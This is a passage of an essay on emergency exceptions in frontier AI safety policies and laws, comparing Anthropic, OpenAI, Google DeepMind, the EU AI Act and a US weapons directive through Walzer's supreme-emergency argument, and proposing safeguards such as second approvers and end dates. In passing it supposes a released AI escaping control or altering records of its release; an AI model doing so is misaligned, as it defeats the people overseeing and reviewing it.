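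For example, Anthropic based its declaration of November 2026 on what it expected from future models. It judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Zinner notes that the company called this assessment uncertain. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, the promise to delay probably doesn't apply. Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model is hard to imagine.

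The requirement to delay would almost never apply when the threat is a rival's AI, because a company that fears being overtaken doesn't have a significant lead. It could apply in a war or pandemic. If a government asked Anthropic to release an AI far ahead of all others, the company would have to delay until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. The July 2026 policy has no equivalent of the old extreme-emergency clause, so the board would have to amend the policy before the company could release the AI any sooner. Anthropic's policy page still listed that version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

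When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report, instead of just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what the company has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. These requirements improve on the 2025 footnote, which did not require such a comparison.

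They are also slow. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. Where its policy calls for outside reviewers, it asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. If the laboratory in the imaginary war followed this timetable, the capital could fall, or the AI could escape, before the laboratory had to tell anyone outside about its decision.

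### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more demanding clause about rivals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

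The last condition prevents two companies from indefinitely using each other as an excuse to weaken safeguards, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. But it ties the minimum to the least careful developer in the world. If that developer's safeguards rated two out of ten, every other company could move down to three and still satisfy this condition. The main remaining limit would then be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI judges its own compliance with that requirement.

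The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This makes the entire framework conditional, but it includes no special procedure for invoking the condition.

A rival's careless product launch could trigger either company's clause, but an emergency in the ordinary sense, such as a pandemic or an invasion, would not.

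### Two exceptions in law

Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act is much closer to the procedure for medicines. The Act requires an assessment before anyone sells or uses certain high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. For exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life and health, a national regulator may allow the use of a specific system while the assessment is under way. The permission is temporary, and the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay.

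The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception mainly postpones formal proof rather than relaxing safety requirements. The regulator must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities can act even faster. In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, they may start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. They could discard a list of suspects from a face-recognition program, but they could not undo a cyberattack that an AI had already launched.

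The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the general start date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements to as late as December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The exemption from assessment is of little use until the assessment becomes compulsory. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the laboratory in the war.

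The American exception applies to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The directive doesn't define "urgent", and almost any need in a losing war would qualify. The directive is also an internal rule, and the Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026 lets a new board waive rules of that kind. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers can object afterwards.

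| Exception | What triggers it | Who decides | Whom they must tell | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme | Apparently the board, after consulting the trust | Governments beforehand, and the public as far as possible | Not stated |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust | The US government, as part of a case for regulation | Not stated |
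| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | Chief executive, policy officer, board and trust | The public, through a partly redacted report | Not stated, but reports appear every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | The public | Not stated |
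| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | National regulator | The Commission and other member states | After a limited period |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Deputy secretary of defense | Not stated | Not stated |

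Only the European exception has an end date. It also covers the least dangerous systems in the table.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Philosophers have debated for decades whether an emergency can justify breaking a rule that otherwise allows no exceptions. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known argument that it can. Walzer holds that governments must not deliberately kill civilians, even to win a just war, except in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and more extreme than ordinary defeat, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people.

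Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain faced a possible Nazi victory, and bombers were its only way to strike Germany itself. Walzer thinks this may have justified the early attacks. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the emergency was passing, but the bombing became much heavier. Most of the German civilians it killed died after this justification no longer applied.

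Anthropic's 2023 clause comes closest to meeting Walzer's conditions, since its example involves an imminent global catastrophe. The Pentagon's waiver falls far short, because an urgent military need can arise in a small war that threatens nobody's survival. The European exception is also easy to invoke, but it permits much less. Clauses based on marginal risk need a different justification, because a company that lowers its safeguards because its rivals have none isn't preventing something worse, as Walzer's leaders are when they do something terrible.

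Meeting the conditions would not be enough to justify release, because the only weapon available in a supreme emergency can still do little to end it. Britain's bombers, for example, were far less effective than their crews believed. In 1941 an official study of photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

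Walzer's argument also rests on the special importance of a people's survival, which limits how far it can support releasing an AI. A government that risks killing everyone to save its own people puts every other people at risk of destruction too. Suppose one of the world's roughly 195 countries faced certain destruction, and an AI would save it unless the AI destroyed every country. An official who gave each country's survival equal weight should accept at most about a 0.5% chance that the AI would destroy them all.

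The philosopher Tony Coady, in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004), objects that Walzer gives states a privilege without good reason. If the survival of a community can justify killing the innocent, a persecuted group without a state could claim the same right, and so could terrorists who say they act for it. Coady also thinks that leaders at war will be too quick to see their own danger as supreme, so it would be safer to treat the ban on killing civilians as absolute.

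A defender of Walzer can answer that no people will accept extermination to obey a rule, and that strict conditions are better than none. This is plausible as a prediction about governments, but less persuasive for companies. A company can't claim that a whole people will die if it loses a competition, unless it is talking about a danger to everybody.

An absolute ban could forbid releasing any AI whose risk of causing a catastrophe is above a fixed level. It could not require zero risk, because nobody can show that a powerful system meets that standard. In the earlier example of a war that would kill 80 million people, no estimate of the danger justified accepting more than a 1% chance that the AI would kill everyone. A government could adopt 1% as a ceiling for wars on that scale and let officials use their judgement below it. Coady's worry would still apply to the risk estimates, because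 a frightened official might lower them until they fell below the ceiling.

### Binding rules and judgement

The case for binding rules is that a team can decide calmly in peacetime what it will refuse to do, which leaves it less room to persuade itself otherwise in a war. Firm rules also let rivals know what to expect. If two developers would each release a risky AI only for fear that the other will, both would benefit from a promise that neither could easily break.

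Emergency rules are hard to write in advance because nobody can foresee the emergency in detail. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were chatbots. By 2026 they could browse the web, use computers and carry out long tasks alone. A rule written in 2023 could easily have required expensive protection against a minor danger and failed to cover a serious one. Karnofsky similarly argues that rigid commitments can oblige a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards.

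Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is some evidence in favour of relying on judgement. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No published commitment seems to have required the pause. In an April 2026 update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) had said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

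A company that pauses voluntarily is free to resume at any time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In an emergency those two positions could conflict, and outsiders would have no rule to hold the company to. Its restraint in calm periods is also weak evidence of what its leaders would do if a foreign rival seemed a week from release.

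Emergency decisions can rely on both rules and judgement. Leaders can commit to a procedure without knowing what the emergency will be. For example, they can promise that no single person will decide and that every permission will end after 14 days. These promises are useful in a pandemic, a war or a race with a rival, whereas a list of required safeguards may be out of date within a year.

### What a better exception would contain

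#### Criteria fixed in advance

The criteria for an emergency exception should refer to events that have already happened, as Perimeter's did, and that people outside the laboratory can check. Officials should also write down the highest risk they would accept from the AI and whose deaths they are counting, since these choices affect the decision about whether to release it more than most facts about the war do.

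Even a numerical criterion can leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's research threshold requires progress to double. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures for the summer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026, while its models were approaching the threshold. It published both changes and gave sensible reasons, but a company that writes, revises and applies its own criterion has a lot of control over the result.

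A default rule for doubtful cases would reduce that control. The company should treat a nearly met criterion as met if it calls for more caution, and as unmet if it permits less. Anthropic followed the first half of this rule in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections without being sure that its model needed them.

The people in charge may also notice too late that they have met a criterion. According to Zinner, Anthropic admitted in a securities filing of 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration in its own research only after it had happened.

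#### A second approver

If two officials would each wrongly approve a release 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly approve it is 4%. If half of each official's errors come from a misleading briefing that both of them read, the chance is about 11%. The second approver therefore needs separate sources of information more than a separate office. Anthropic's trust would be more independent if it questioned outside reviewers directly before voting, and the policy already lets it request an external review.

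A second approver will sometimes block a release that should go ahead. If each official independently rejects 20% of justified releases, both will approve only 64% of them, compared with 80% for one official. This is a serious drawback if the threat and the AI are equally dangerous, but it is usually worth accepting if the AI could kill everyone and the threat could not.

Two officials of the same government may also think only of their own citizens. An approver from an allied country would bring a different view, though a government fighting for its survival might refuse to share the secret. The government could also warn a rival before a release. Amodei notes that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A warning over such a hotline might keep China from mistaking a defensive release for the start of an attack, but it would also give China time to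 strike first.

#### An end date

The British bombing campaign shows why an emergency permission should expire. But an end date achieves little if the person who wants the permission can extend it alone. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 every year for more than four decades. Each renewal should therefore require the second approver's consent and new evidence that the original threat still exists.

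An emergency exception can expire while the AI released under it keeps running. An end date works when the AI gives advice, serves a small group of users or takes some kinds of autonomous action, as long as people can still switch it off. It doesn't work once the developer has published the weights. An exception with an end date should therefore cover only releases the developer can reverse, and staff should practise the shutdown beforehand.

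#### Review afterwards

Walzer believes that leaders who break the rules in a supreme emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt, even if they had no better choice. After the war, Britain did not give Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the honours it gave other commanders. Harris had carried out a policy that the government approved, but Walzer sees Britain's treatment of him as a small step towards admitting that the bombing had been wrong.

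A review of a decision to release an AI would need a record, made before the release, of the estimates, the objections and the alternatives that officials rejected. Someone outside the laboratory should hold a copy, since the AI or its supporters might later alter the original. Knowing that investigators will read the record should make officials more careful with their estimates. The prospect of a review will have much less effect on a ruler who expects to die within a month, and no effect on a decision that leaves nobody to investigate it.

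#### Changes to the exception itself

A company can avoid all these conditions by rewriting its policy. Under its current rules, Anthropic can change the policy with the board's approval, in consultation with the trust, and publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The board could therefore remove a limit quickly without declaring an emergency.

A waiting period would close this gap. Changes that loosen the policy would take effect after 90 days, while changes that tighten it could take effect immediately. A company that needed to act sooner would have to use the emergency exception, which requires a second approver and an end date. A company might still have to choose between its policy and keeping up with competitors, but employees, customers and governments would have 90 days to respond before the weaker rules applied. A law could impose the same delay on every developer in a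 country, so that no domestic rival gained an advantage from a shorter one.
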